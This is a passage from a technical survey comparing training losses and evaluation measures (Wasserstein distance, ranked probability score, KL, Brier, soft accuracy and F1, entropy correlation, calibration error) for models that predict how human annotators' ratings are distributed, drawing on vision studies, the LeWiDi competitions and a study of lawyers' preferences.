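In general, finding the Wasserstein distance means searching over every way of moving the votes. On a rating scale, adding up the gaps between the cumulative shares gives the same answer without the search. If 50% of raters gave a reply a 2 or lower and the model predicts 80%, at least 30% of the votes have to cross the boundary between 2 and 3. The same reasoning applies at every boundary, so the total work is at least the sum of the gaps, Σ |Pₙ − Qₙ|. Matching the votes in order from lowest to highest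 reaches this minimum, because no two votes then cross the same boundary in opposite directions.

Each boundary also poses a yes-or-no question about a single vote: is it n or lower? The model's probability of "yes" is Qₙ. If the penalty is the squared error, its expected value is

Pₙ(1 − Qₙ)² + (1 − Pₙ)Qₙ² = (Pₙ − Qₙ)² + Pₙ(1 − Pₙ),

which is lowest at Qₙ = Pₙ. Adding up the squared gaps over the boundaries gives the ranked probability score, which is therefore a set of Brier scores, one for each possible cutoff. The absolute error lacks this property, which is why Wasserstein distance is biased when votes are few.

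Vision papers call the ranked probability score "squared earth mover's distance", which is slightly misleading because the score squares each gap before adding them up, rather than squaring their sum. For the harm item, prediction A has a Wasserstein distance of 0.6, whose square is 0.36, but its ranked probability score is 0.18.

### Ordered losses in computer vision

In *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (2015), Frogner, Zhang and colleagues used Wasserstein distance as a loss for supervised learning, which they believed no one had done before. They wanted to penalize a network less for confusing a Siberian husky with an Eskimo dog than for confusing a dog with a cat. Such labels do not lie on a line, so the shortcut for ordered labels does not apply, and solving the full transport problem at every training step is slow. They instead used a faster approximation that subtracts a multiple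 of the transport plan's entropy from the transport cost.

An experiment on handwritten digits tested the effect of distance by setting the penalty for predicting digit i when the true digit was k to |i − k| raised to a power. With a power near zero, all wrong digits had almost the same penalty, and the network became certain of the right one. As the power grew, the predictions spread over neighbouring digits and approached a uniform distribution.

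The approximation probably explains this. When an image has one correct digit k, the only way to move the votes is to send them all to k, so the approximate loss is Σ qᵢdᵢₖ − H(q)/λ, where dᵢₖ is the cost, H(q) is the entropy of the prediction and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. The best prediction is then proportional to exp(−λdᵢₖ). Frogner and colleagues scaled all distances below 1, so raising them to a high power pushes most of them towards zero and flattens the prediction. Rating scales do not need the approximation, so they avoid this source of blur.

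In their main experiment, a model predicted which of 1,000 tags applied to Flickr photographs, with distances between tags based on the meanings of the words. Adding the Wasserstein loss to KL divergence gave the best predictions.

In *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*, Hou, Yu and Samaras chose the squared loss because it usually converges faster than the absolute version. They did not discuss its statistical advantage. Their largest test on ordered classes used 26,000 photographs of faces in eight age groups. The table gives the percentage of faces placed in the right group, and then the percentage placed at most one group away.

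| Network | Cross-entropy | Regression | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AlexNet | 53.0 / 85.7 | 49.8 / 85.1 | 57.0 / 90.4 |
| ResNet | 58.1 / 90.3 | 57.3 / 91.8 | 61.9 / 93.1 |
| ResNet, pretrained | 60.1 / 92.1 | 60.8 / 94.3 | 62.2 / 94.3 |
| VGG-16, pretrained | 60.9 / 92.8 | 56.5 / 94.0 | 59.2 / 92.6 |

The ordered loss beat cross-entropy on three of the four networks, with two to four percentage points more exact matches. Hou and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each method, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But each face has a single correct age group, so although the experiment shows that order helps a network find the right answer, it doesn't test whether order helps predict disagreement.

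Photo ratings do have disagreement. The AVA dataset contains about 255,000 photographs from an amateur photography site, each scored from 1 to 10 by about 200 people. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Aesthetic Score Distribution through Cumulative Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, trained the same network with different losses and scored each version on several measures. Their own loss applies the Jensen–Shannon formula to the cumulative shares at each score. These are the test results on three of the measures:

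| Training loss | Symmetric KL | Ranked probability score | Cumulative Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.728 | 0.323 | 0.068 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.527 | 0.326 | 0.053 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.442 | 0.279 | 0.049 |
| Symmetric KL | 0.389 | 0.270 | 0.044 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.502 | 0.294 | 0.049 |
| Cumulative Jensen–Shannon | 0.382 | 0.266 | 0.041 |

The network trained on the ranked probability score did worse on that score than networks trained with cross-entropy or symmetric KL (the average of KL in both directions), neither of which uses the order of the ratings. For four of the six losses, a network trained with a different loss did better on that loss's own measure. Each photo had hundreds of votes, so sampling noise cannot explain this, and the likely cause is how well each loss works for training the network. Jin and colleagues kept most of the network fixed and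 passed each of the ten outputs through its own sigmoid function, so the predicted shares did not have to add up to 1. Using a softmax instead might change how the losses rank.

Cumulative Jensen–Shannon divergence gives different values to mirror-image errors at the two ends of the scale because its formula uses the share of raters at or below each score but not the share above it. If a model moves 0.3 of the harm item's votes from 1 to 2, the divergence is 0.048, but if it moves 0.3 from 5 to 4, the divergence is 0.015. This flaw matters more for harm ratings than for photographs because, on a scale where 5 means very harmful, the loss gives the smallest penalty for underestimating the most serious ratings. Including the share above each score makes the divergence 0.063 for both errors.

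In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) trained networks with a ten-way softmax on AVA, using a squared cumulative loss. Their tables compare different networks, so they can't guide the choice of loss, but they report results for the mean and standard deviation separately. The best network's predicted mean scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human means. For the standard deviation, which measures how much people disagreed, the correlation was 0.23. The Wasserstein distance was about half a point on the ten-point scale, so a small distance can come mostly from predicting the mean well.

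Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ordinal Label Distribution Learning*, paired three ordinary losses with ordered versions. Cumulative absolute distance is the Wasserstein distance under another name. The second pairing sets the Brier score against a "quadratic form distance" that weights each pair of labels by similarity, 1 − |j − k|/(K − 1). Wen and colleagues describe it as modelling the meaning of the labels. Write eⱼ for the error in label j's share. Because the errors sum to zero, the squared distance is

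−Σ eⱼeₖ |j − k|/(K − 1) = 2 Σ (Pₙ − Qₙ)²/(K − 1),

which is the ranked probability score multiplied by a constant. Wen and colleagues trained on this squared version, so their study includes a direct comparison between the ranked probability score and Wasserstein distance as losses.

They tested the losses on AVA, on 5,500 faces that 60 people each rated for beauty from 1 to 5, and on two collections of faces labelled with ages. The results for ratings are Wasserstein distances, apparently divided by the number of scores, and those for ages are average errors in years.

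| Training loss | Beauty | AVA | Age (Morph) | Age (ChaLearn16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 0.055 | 0.052 | 7.99 | 15.80 |
| Wasserstein | 0.048 | 0.049 | 6.41 | 8.27 |
| Brier | 0.066 | 0.059 | 11.92 | 17.39 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.045 | 0.050 | 2.24 | 5.56 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.053 | 0.052 | 2.52 | 5.79 |
| Cumulative Jensen–Shannon | 0.049 | 0.048 | 2.39 | 5.06 |
| KL | not tested | not tested | 2.95 | 5.81 |

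Each ordered loss performed better than its unordered counterpart in every case. On ratings, the differences among the ordered losses are about as small as the reported variation, and training on Wasserstein distance did not give the lowest Wasserstein distance on either ratings dataset. The differences are much clearer on ages, which have dozens of possible labels. On Morph, training on Wasserstein distance gave almost three times the error of training on the ranked probability score.

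The missing entries matter because KL is the loss that most people would otherwise use. A method that combines KL with a loss for ranking the labels scored 0.050 on both rating datasets, close to the ordered losses. Together with Jin and colleagues' results, this suggests that KL does nearly as well as the ordered losses on ratings with many votes, even when the evaluation measure uses the order.

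### Sarcasm, paraphrases and sentence similarity

For the 2025 competition on learning from disagreement, Ignatev and colleagues used two of Wen's losses to train the last six layers of the language model RoBERTa on two datasets. One has 5,628 training examples of conversational replies, and at least four people rated each reply for sarcasm from 1 to 6. The other is the much smaller paraphrase dataset. The table gives Wasserstein distances on test items, with the variation over three random seeds.

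| Training loss | Sarcasm | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative Jensen–Shannon | 0.831 ± 0.01 | 1.677 ± 0.10 |
| Wasserstein | 0.800 ± 0.01 | 1.590 ± 0.12 |
| No training, always the most frequent answer | 1.169 | 3.23 |

The winning loss is also the test metric, as Ignatev and colleagues acknowledge. With only four votes per item, it also favours predictions without tails in both training and testing. The sarcasm difference is probably real on this metric, but the paraphrase difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. Ignatev and colleagues did not report results for cross-entropy or the ranked probability score alone, so the experiment cannot show whether either would have done better.

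It is also hard to tell how good 0.800 is. If opinions were spread evenly over the six scores, the exact annotator distribution would have an expected distance of 0.90 from a sample of four votes. If they were split evenly between two neighbouring scores, the expected distance would be only 0.19. Most items probably fall somewhere between, so sampling noise could account for much or little of the remaining distance.

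Benito-Santos and Ghajari (2025), in *Beyond Averages*, studied 7,890 sentence pairs that crowd workers had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They trained one RoBERTa model to predict the average rating, which is what most projects use, and another on the separate votes, with five seeds each. They turned each predicted average into a distribution by placing a bell curve around it, and adjusted the vote-trained model's confidence with temperature scaling.

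The measure is a Wasserstein distance with unequal steps between the scores. The baseline is a model trained on average ratings from a different collection, mostly of pairs on which raters agreed.

| Model | Most disagreement | Middle third | Least disagreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0493 | 0.0280 | 0.0233 | 0.0335 |
| Trained on averages | 0.0481 | 0.0264 | 0.0188 | 0.0311 |
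| Trained on votes | 0.0564 | 0.0246 | 0.0216 | 0.0342 |
| Trained on votes, with temperature scaling | 0.0486 | 0.0223 | 0.0178 | 0.0296 |

Before temperature scaling, the model trained on votes did worst on the most contested pairs, where the votes should have been most useful. Its loss, the "ordinal log-loss", may be responsible. For each vote, this loss sums −log(1 − qᵢ) over the labels, weighting each term by the 1.5 power of the label's distance from the vote. With two labels, this is ordinary log loss. With more than two, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is generally not the annotator distribution. For the harm item with equal steps, that prediction is about (0.02, 0.29, 0.37, 0.29, 0.02). Votes that were mostly 1 or 5 would train the model to predict mostly 2s, 3s and 4s, because a middling score is never very far from any vote. Temperature scaling cannot correct such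 a prediction, since it leaves the order of the probabilities unchanged.

The comparison also puts the unadjusted vote-trained model at a disadvantage, because every other model in the table used information from the test item's own votes, which would not exist for a new pair. For those models, Benito-Santos and Ghajari tuned a separate temperature, or a separate width for the bell curve, for each combination of majority label and level of disagreement. They suggest predicting the level of disagreement or using one temperature for everything, but they did not test either. Of the two adjusted models, which both have this advantage, the one trained on votes had an average distance about 5% lower but did no better on the most contested pairs.

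*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* (ICML 2026) argues that averaging ratings, or reducing the scale to a few classes or a yes-or-no decision, causes miscalibration on subjective tasks. It proposes training directly on the distribution of ratings instead. Across several tasks, this brought predictions closer to the human distributions and improved calibration, with similar or better predictive performance. It also greatly reduced the need to adjust the model after training.

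The sentence-similarity model, by contrast, beat the model trained on averages only after temperature scaling. The ordinal log-loss may explain why the two results differ, because keeping the votes instead of averaging them helps only if reproducing them lowers the loss.

### When the steps are unequal

Wen and colleagues explicitly assume equal steps between scores, which is doubtful for harm. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) notes that averaging also treats a scale that only ranks answers as if it had equal intervals, and that it hides differences of opinion. *LLM-Rubric* still uses both averages and individual predictions, because low averages show which conversations most judges dislike, while individual predictions show which ones trouble a particular judge.

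Benito-Santos and Ghajari estimated the distances from the data with a formula by Klaus Krippendorff. It adds up the votes on the two scores and every score between them, subtracts half the votes on the two end scores, and squares the result. The distance between two scores therefore depends on how often raters use them. If 60% of all votes in a harm dataset are 1s and each other score has 10%, the step from 1 to 2 is about 12 times as large as the step from 4 to 5, only because most replies are harmless. This is a strange way to decide how serious an error is, though it may suit a measure of agreement between raters.

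Hou and colleagues instead learned distances from the network's features. On the age data, the 15–20 group was closer to 25–32 than to 8–13, which is sensible for faces. For harm, however, such distances would reflect which replies have similar features, and a dangerous reply can closely resemble a harmless one.

A simpler remedy is to weight the boundaries in the ranked probability score. Each squared gap is lowest when the model predicts the true share at that boundary, so any positive weights leave the best prediction unchanged. A platform that acts on scores of 4 and 5 could therefore give most weight to the boundary between 3 and 4. The weights would reflect which errors matter to the platform, without anyone having to decide how far apart the scores are.

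### Blurred predictions for polarised items

The ordered measures' tolerance for blur is a more serious problem, because a blurred prediction can miss the polarisation entirely and still score better than one that shows it. For the harm item, the prediction (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) has a single peak at 3, yet its Wasserstein distance is 1.0, lower than the 1.2 for prediction B, which shows two camps but gets their sizes wrong. The blurred prediction also has the better ranked probability score, 0.26 against 0.36. Squaring the gaps removes the bias caused by sparse votes but does not make the measure more sensitive to the shape of the distribution.

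Ignatev and colleagues tried to counter blur by averaging their models' predictions with those of a model trained on mean absolute error. This barely changed the results (0.797 on sarcasm and 1.558 on paraphrases, with the Wasserstein loss). But they measured them in Wasserstein distance, which could have missed an improvement in shape.

The photo experiments provide little evidence about polarised items, because few photographs seem to get polarised ratings. Talebi and Milanfar report that a bell curve closely approximates the ratings of photos with averages between 2 and 8, which covers nearly all of AVA. Jin and colleagues treat departures from a bell curve as a sign of unreliable ratings. The best version of their method uses kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, to give such photos less weight in training. By their formula, the harm item would get a weight of about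 0.3. This weighting improved results on photographs, but in a safety dataset it would make the model learn least from the replies that divide people into opposing camps.

The sentence-similarity results suggest the same thing. The model that used a bell curve, which has only one peak, did as well on the most contested pairs as the adjusted model trained on votes. Either few of those pairs split the annotators into two groups, or the distance did not give better scores to models that captured the split.

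For polarised items, the ranked probability score therefore needs to be paired with a measure that compares the labels one by one. Soft cross-entropy is a natural choice because it heavily penalises a model that nearly rules out a score many raters chose. The two can also be added together as a training loss, since both are lowest at the annotator distribution and so is their sum. Frogner and colleagues got their best results from a similar mixture, but they used the unsquared distance and tested it on photo tags. None of these studies tried the sum of soft cross-entropy and the ranked probability score on human ratings, though it would be easy to test on any harm dataset that has kept its raw votes.

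## Tests of the evaluation measures themselves

Researchers can judge a training loss by the models it produces, but they need an outside standard to judge an evaluation measure. They have tried three: a list of properties that a good measure should have, experience from competitions, and the preferences of human experts.

### The case against cross-entropy

In *Soft Metrics for Evaluation with Disagreements*, Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024) proposed properties that an ideal measure should satisfy and checked existing measures against them. According to Leonardelli and colleagues' summary, cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively in several ways, and Manhattan and Euclidean distance are more suitable when there are two labels. With more than two labels, Rizzi and colleagues found limitations in all the measures they analysed.

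Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, describe two of the complaints about cross-entropy, partly crediting an earlier paper by Rizzi's team. The lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of the votes, so scores on different datasets are not comparable. Cross-entropy is also asymmetric, so the penalty depends on the particular vote shares involved as well as the distance between them. A measure without these problems would give every perfect prediction the same score and errors of equal size the same penalty.

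Raw cross-entropy fails the first requirement because it can penalize a perfect prediction more than a poor one. If all raters call a reply safe and the model gives "safe" a probability of only 0.6, the penalty is 0.51. The penalty rises to 0.69 for a reply on which the raters split evenly and the model predicts exactly that split.

Subtracting the entropy of the votes fixes this, because the penalties become KL divergences of 0.51 and 0. It cannot change which system scores best on a dataset, since the entropy is the same for every system. The objection is therefore a good reason to report KL divergence instead of soft cross-entropy, but not to abandon logarithmic penalties.

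The second complaint still applies after the subtraction. If 30% of raters say "unsafe" and the model predicts 10%, the KL divergence is 0.15. If 10% say "unsafe" and the model predicts 30%, it is 0.12. The Manhattan distance is 0.4 in both cases. Whether this difference is a fault depends on the use. A moderator may well want a measure that penalises underestimating the share of objectors more than overestimating it.

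This way of testing measures also fails to show that the two measures Rizzi and colleagues prefer for binary tasks, Manhattan and Euclidean distance, are the same up to a constant factor. With two labels, an error of d in one share means an error of the same size in the other, so Manhattan distance is 2d and Euclidean distance is √2 × d. Squaring the Euclidean distance before averaging over items gives the Brier score, which *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* reports alongside cross-entropy and Manhattan distance.

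The Brier score also gives every perfect match a zero and penalizes equal errors equally. On a single item, it ranks any two predictions the same way as the other two distances. But with few votes per item, the Brier score is the only one of the three for which predicting the annotator distribution gives the best average score. This difference comes from the sampling of votes, so it doesn't show up in requirements that compare one prediction with one known distribution.

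### Cross-entropy in the first two competitions

The Learning with Disagreements competition has had three editions, and several of Rizzi's co-authors helped organise them. In *SemEval-2021 Task 12*, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) scored systems on five datasets by F1 against reference labels and by soft cross-entropy. More than 100 groups signed up, but only one submitted final predictions, so the results are mostly a comparison between that team's system and the organisers' own models.

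The model with the better F1 sometimes had the worse cross-entropy. On the LabelMe photographs, the team's model had a lower F1 than the organisers' majority-label model (0.784 against 0.806) but a much better cross-entropy (1.77 against 2.83). A good cross-entropy also does not prove that a model learned from disagreement. On CIFAR-10H, the team trained a stronger network on majority labels and beat the organisers' soft-label model on both scores, with a cross-entropy of 0.83 against 1.05.

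Uma and colleagues also used different formulas to turn votes into test targets. A softmax of a few votes blurs the vote shares, so when it is the target, a system that reproduces the exact shares scores worse than one that reproduces the blurred shares.

The 2023 edition had 30 competing teams and four datasets of hateful, abusive, offensive or misogynistic language, all with two labels. Cross-entropy became the main score. Its results on ArMIS, a set of Arabic tweets that three people labelled for misogyny and sexism, show how differently the scores can rank systems:

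| System | F1 | Cross-entropy | Rank by cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALI | 83.2 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Lon-eå | 84.8 | 0.666 | 14 |
| Nitrogen_pump | 41.7 | 0.688 | 17 |
| MIND | 49.0 | 7.845 | 22 |
| Always the most common label | 41.7 | 8.908 | 23 |
| babysong | 59.4 | 11.595 | 24 |

Predicting 0.5 for every tweet gives a cross-entropy of log 2, or 0.693, however the annotators voted. Lon-eå tied for the best F1, but its cross-entropy was only slightly better than 0.693. Nitrogen_pump had the same F1 as the baseline that always picks the most common label, but on cross-entropy it finished far ahead of systems that identified more of the misogyny.

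The very large scores probably come from predictions at or near 0 and 1. Cross-entropy is infinite when a model gives zero probability to a label that someone chose, so scoring software replaces the zero with a tiny number. Each vote for that label then adds a penalty of 13.8 if the number is one in a million and 27.6 if it is one in a trillion. The penalty therefore depends on a programmer's default. This is a stronger objection to cross-entropy than its non-zero minimum, and it also applies to KL divergence.

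Leonardelli and colleagues then split the test items by how much the annotators agreed. On the most contested items, the 14 best systems chose the wrong label 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. F1 and cross-entropy correlated moderately on items where annotators mostly agreed and weakly where they did not. The organisers concluded that cross-entropy is the more appropriate score for subjective tasks. The weak correlation alone cannot show which score is better, but the 46% error rate is a fair argument against F1, because the organisers had picked the "correct" label at random when annotators tied, and no system can predict a random choice.

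### The 2025 competition

For the third edition, the organisers dropped cross-entropy, citing Rizzi and colleagues. They used Manhattan distance for irony and natural language inference, and Wasserstein distance for the sarcasm and paraphrase scales. (Annotators could give several labels in the inference task, so its score averages a separate yes-or-no distance for each label.) These are the leading results, with each system's rank on the dataset in brackets:

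| Team | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 (1) | 0.422 (1) | 1.200 (1) | 0.449 (3) |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 (1) | 0.469 (6) | 1.120 (1) | 0.382 (3) |
| twinhter | 0.835 (5) | 0.447 (5) | 0.983 (1) | 0.233 (1) |
| McMaster | 0.803 (3) | 0.439 (3) | 1.605 (4) | 0.638 (7) |
| PromotionGo | – | 0.428 (1) | – | – |
| Uncertain (Mis)Takes | – | – | – | 0.308 (1) |
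| Most frequent answer | 1.170 (7) | 0.518 (8) | 3.231 (7) | 0.595 (7) |
| Random | 1.543 (11) | 0.687 (11) | 3.350 (7) | 0.676 (9) |

Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, which came first and second overall, showed large language models examples of each annotator's earlier answers. DeMeVa tied for first on both rating-scale datasets but came sixth on the irony dataset. Its method may suit rating scales better, or Manhattan distance may penalize its predictions more than Wasserstein distance does. The competition scored each dataset with only one measure, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

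The organisers treated systems as tied when a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems item by item, found no significant difference. On paraphrases, systems scoring from 0.983 to 1.200 tied for first. On irony, a system scoring 0.428 tied for first, but one scoring 0.439 came third. Irony had 3,756 test items, whereas the whole paraphrase dataset has 500 pairs, so the test could detect much smaller differences on irony. The larger test set makes the irony ranking less likely to be due to chance, but it doesn't correct for a bias in the measure.

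Leonardelli and colleagues judge the new measures "intuitive and robust" and note that zero always indicates a perfect match. They base this assessment on the definitions of the measures, without supporting experiments. They acknowledge that the maximum Wasserstein distance varies with the scale, so scores on different scales are still not comparable.

To get a perfect score, a model must match the few votes collected for each item. Irony items have between 2 and 21 votes each, and Ignatev and colleagues give the average as 5.02. If 30% of people would find each reply ironic and every reply had five votes, a model that predicted 30% every time would still have an average Manhattan distance of 0.35. With a true share of 50%, the distance for a correct prediction would be 0.375. The winning score of 0.422 may therefore be much closer to the best achievable score than to zero, and small gaps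 between the leading teams may partly reflect how their systems handle sampling noise.

### The team that trained on the test measure

PromotionGo entered only the irony task and tied for first. Huang, Abeynayake and Cui (2025, *PromotionGo at LeWiDi-2025*) trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on absolute error so that the loss would match the score. They also translated the training examples into nine languages and averaged five models, each trained on a different fifth of the data.

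Without those additions, the model trained on absolute error scored 0.451, which was 0.034 better than the same model trained with cross-entropy. The model trained on KL divergence did substantially worse than both. KL and soft cross-entropy have identical gradients, so the cause cannot be that KL is too sensitive to mismatched distributions, as Huang and colleagues suggest. A coding error, a different scaling of the loss or variation between runs is more likely, and any of these would also make the 0.034 difference less certain.

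Other results also suggest some instability. Swapping the order of post and reply in extra training examples worsened the score to 0.473, and adding a written instruction worsened it to 0.464, yet using both improved it to 0.428. Combining translation and averaging brought it to 0.392, a larger improvement than changing the loss produced. This beats the official score of 0.428, but Huang and colleagues found it by comparing 16 configurations, mostly through the competition's scoring platform, so part of the gain could come from selecting a configuration that scored well by chance.

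They measured all of this in Manhattan distance and acknowledge that absolute error remains untested on other measures. The choice of measure matters because, with few votes, a model gets the lowest expected Manhattan distance by predicting the median observed share, which may differ from the true share. The next table gives the expected distance on items with five votes each for a model that predicts the true share of "ironic" votes and for one that predicts the share with the lowest expected distance.

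| True share | Score for predicting it | Best-scoring prediction | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.155 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.236 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.20 | 0.262 | 0.20 | 0.262 |
| 0.30 | 0.346 | 0.20 | 0.334 |
| 0.40 | 0.332 | 0.40 | 0.332 |
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.375 |

The measure rewards leaning towards the majority, but unevenly. A model that knows the true share of people who would call each reply ironic scores best by rounding that share roughly to the nearest fifth. For a share of 0.15, this means predicting slightly too many ironic votes. The distortion is serious for small minorities, because the best prediction is zero whenever the share is below about 13%.

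The gains in the table are as large as the differences that decided the ranking. Predicting 0.20 when the truth is 0.30 improves the score by 0.011, which is the gap between PromotionGo in first place and McMaster in third. Ignoring a 10% minority improves it by 0.036, slightly more than PromotionGo gained from changing the loss. The published scores don't show whether PromotionGo's model understated minority shares in this way or simply learned better. The Brier score of the same predictions could help distinguish the two, since understating the minority does not improve it.

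### Soft accuracy and soft F1

Kurniawan and colleagues arrived at the same measure through research on classifying satellite images. A patch of an image is often partly water and partly forest, so researchers in that field label the degree to which it belongs to each class. Soft accuracy compares the human and model degrees for each class, takes the smaller of the two as their overlap, and adds up the overlaps.

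Some earlier work multiplied the degrees instead of taking their minimum. The product is flawed because it gives a perfect prediction of an even split a score of only 0.5, while the minimum gives it 1. Soft accuracy equals one minus half the Manhattan distance, so Opt-ICL's distance of 0.422 on irony corresponds to a soft accuracy of 0.789. The two measures always rank systems identically, so soft accuracy has the same bias towards majorities.

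Soft F1 extends the idea to tasks where a rater can choose several labels. For one label, it is twice the total overlap between the human and predicted shares, divided by the sum of all those shares. Soft macro F1 averages this score over the labels, and soft micro F1 pools the labels before computing the score.

Soft macro F1 can reveal a neglected label. Suppose all raters call nine of ten replies safe, half call the tenth unsafe, and a model predicts "safe" with certainty every time. The model's soft accuracy is 0.95. Its soft F1 is 0.97 for "safe" but 0 for "unsafe", so its soft macro F1 is only 0.49.

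The Jensen–Shannon score (one minus the divergence in bits) can be much higher than soft accuracy for the same prediction, as it was for the even split predicted as (0.2, 0.8), because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error, while soft accuracy falls in direct proportion to it.

The problem is worse with many labels. On the legal dataset, a model trained on majority labels had a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.985 and a soft micro F1 of 0.645. Lawyers could choose from 33 areas of law, and the Jensen–Shannon score averages over all of them, including the many that are obviously irrelevant. If every lawyer chose the same single area and a model predicted none, the score would still be 0.97. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is good, although the score may still rank systems sensibly.

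### What the lawyers preferred

Kurniawan and colleagues asked 18 practising lawyers to compare model predictions on that dataset, to find out which measure ranks systems as people would. The dataset contains requests for help sent to Justice Connect, an Australian charity that provides free legal assistance. Each lawyer first read a request and picked the relevant areas of law. The lawyer then saw the predictions of two models, which differed only in training method, and chose the more accurate one, both or neither.

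The 13 training methods form 78 pairs. Each pair received about eight judgments for RoBERTa and eight for LLaMA, or roughly 1,250 in all, on 445 requests. The rank centrality algorithm turned these judgments into scores. It is based on a random walk between methods that moves more often towards a method that beats the current one, and each method's score is the share of time the walk spends there. The table gives the correlation between these scores and each measure, with p-values in brackets.

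| Measure | RoBERTa | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 0.79 (0.001) | 0.00 (0.98) |
| Macro F1 | 0.77 (0.005) | 0.09 (0.78) |
| Soft micro F1 | 0.80 (0.001) | 0.34 (0.25) |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.21 (0.49) |
| Jensen–Shannon score | 0.67 (0.005) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 (0.28) | 0.13 (0.69) |

Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that the Jensen–Shannon score and soft micro F1 are among the best measures. They recommend reporting both and relying on soft micro F1 when a single, easily understood number is needed.

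The evidence for this is weak. None of the LLaMA correlations is statistically significant. For RoBERTa, ordinary micro F1, which ignores the size of any disagreement, did as well as its soft version and better than the Jensen–Shannon score. Each correlation also uses at most 13 methods. With RoBERTa, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.45 to 0.94 for soft micro F1 and 0.20 to 0.89 for the Jensen–Shannon score, so the study does not establish which of the two is better.

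The lawyers also judged something different from what a soft measure is meant to capture. Each lawyer had just written down a personal answer and then judged which prediction was "more accurate". A lawyer who thinks a request is purely about housing may prefer a prediction that gives housing nearly all the probability, even if half of all lawyers would see a neighbourhood dispute. The study measures how useful predictions look to individual experts, who cannot directly see how closely a prediction matches the views of other experts.

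### Is entropy correlation a poor measure?

Entropy correlation did worst with RoBERTa and was close to zero with LLaMA, and Kurniawan and colleagues call it a poor measure. However, it measures whether a model is more uncertain about requests that divide lawyers than about requests that do not, which the lawyers could not judge from two predictions for a single request.

In a simulation from the same study, entropy correlation was also almost unrelated to the other measures. But the simulated predictions were random distributions, apparently drawn independently of the simulated votes, so the entropies of the two would be correlated only by chance. The simulation therefore does not show how the measure behaves for models that have learned something.

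On real data, the soft measures sometimes agree with each other. TwHIN-BERT and LLaMA, trained on the majority labels of a dataset of offensive tweets, both had an accuracy of 81%, but TwHIN-BERT scored higher on soft accuracy (0.81 against 0.77), the Jensen–Shannon score (0.92 against 0.86) and entropy correlation (0.38 against 0.22).

Entropy correlation is unsuitable for ranking systems by itself. If raters split 90–10 on some items and 60–40 on others, a model that predicts those splits with the two labels swapped has a perfect entropy correlation. The correlation can be useful as a second measure, because it exposes a weakness of distance measures that *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out. A model that predicts nearly 0.5 for everything scores well on contested items because the votes there are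 also near 0.5. The paper therefore reports both a rank correlation between model uncertainty and vote entropy, to test whether the model finds the contested items, and separate measures of how far its predictions are from the votes.

### Three models that the measures rank differently

The conflict between the measures is easiest to see when the true shares are known. Suppose 10% of people would call each reply in one half of a test set unsafe, 50% would do so in the other half, and each reply has five votes. One model predicts both shares exactly. Another understates both by ten percentage points, predicting 0 and 0.4. A third cannot tell the replies apart and always predicts 0.3. Their expected scores are:

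| Measure | Exact | Understated | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan (lower is better) | 0.306 | 0.288 | 0.470 |
| Soft accuracy (higher) | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.765 |
| Jensen–Shannon score (higher) | 0.955 | 0.945 | 0.910 |
| Brier (lower) | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.148 |
| KL divergence (lower) | finite | infinite | finite |
| Entropy correlation (higher) | 0.63 | 0.63 | undefined |

Manhattan distance and soft accuracy give the better score to the model that predicts nobody would object to half the replies. The Brier score and KL divergence rank the exact model higher. The Jensen–Shannon score does too in this case, but it also gives 0.91 to a model that has learned nothing about individual replies. Entropy correlation doesn't distinguish the exact model from the understated one, because shifting all the predicted entropies by a constant or rescaling them doesn't change the correlation. The exact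 model's entropy correlation is only 0.63, since five votes give a noisy estimate of how much people disagree.

For ranking systems on unordered labels with few votes, this favours the Brier score or KL divergence over Manhattan distance, the measure that the 2025 competition adopted. The Brier score is safer when systems may output hard labels, because under KL divergence a single zero probability for a label that an annotator chose can ruin an otherwise good system's score. This preference is based only on mathematics, since neither the competitions nor the lawyers compared these two measures with Manhattan distance. Rescoring the 2025 irony submissions with the Brier score would be an easy first test.

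## Calibration when there is no single right label

Most papers on calibration report expected calibration error (ECE), which requires a correct label for every item. To compute it, researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by the probability of the top label. In each bin they compare the average probability (the confidence) with the share of top labels that are correct (the accuracy), and then average the gaps:

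ECE = Σ (nⱼ/n) |accuracyⱼ − confidenceⱼ|,

where nⱼ of the n items fall in bin j.

Suppose that for each of 100 replies, 60% of people would call it safe. A model that reports 60% "safe" every time matches the annotator distribution exactly. But if the majority vote of a large panel decides the correct label, "safe" is correct for all 100 replies, so the model has an accuracy of 1, a confidence of 0.6 and an ECE of 0.4. A model that reports 100% "safe" every time has an ECE of 0.

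The confidence that gives the lowest ECE also depends on the number of raters. With five raters, the majority label is "safe" for only 68% of such replies, but with 51 raters it is "safe" for about 93%. The best confidence is therefore 0.68 in one dataset and about 0.93 in the other, although opinions are the same in both.

### A perfect model that fails the test

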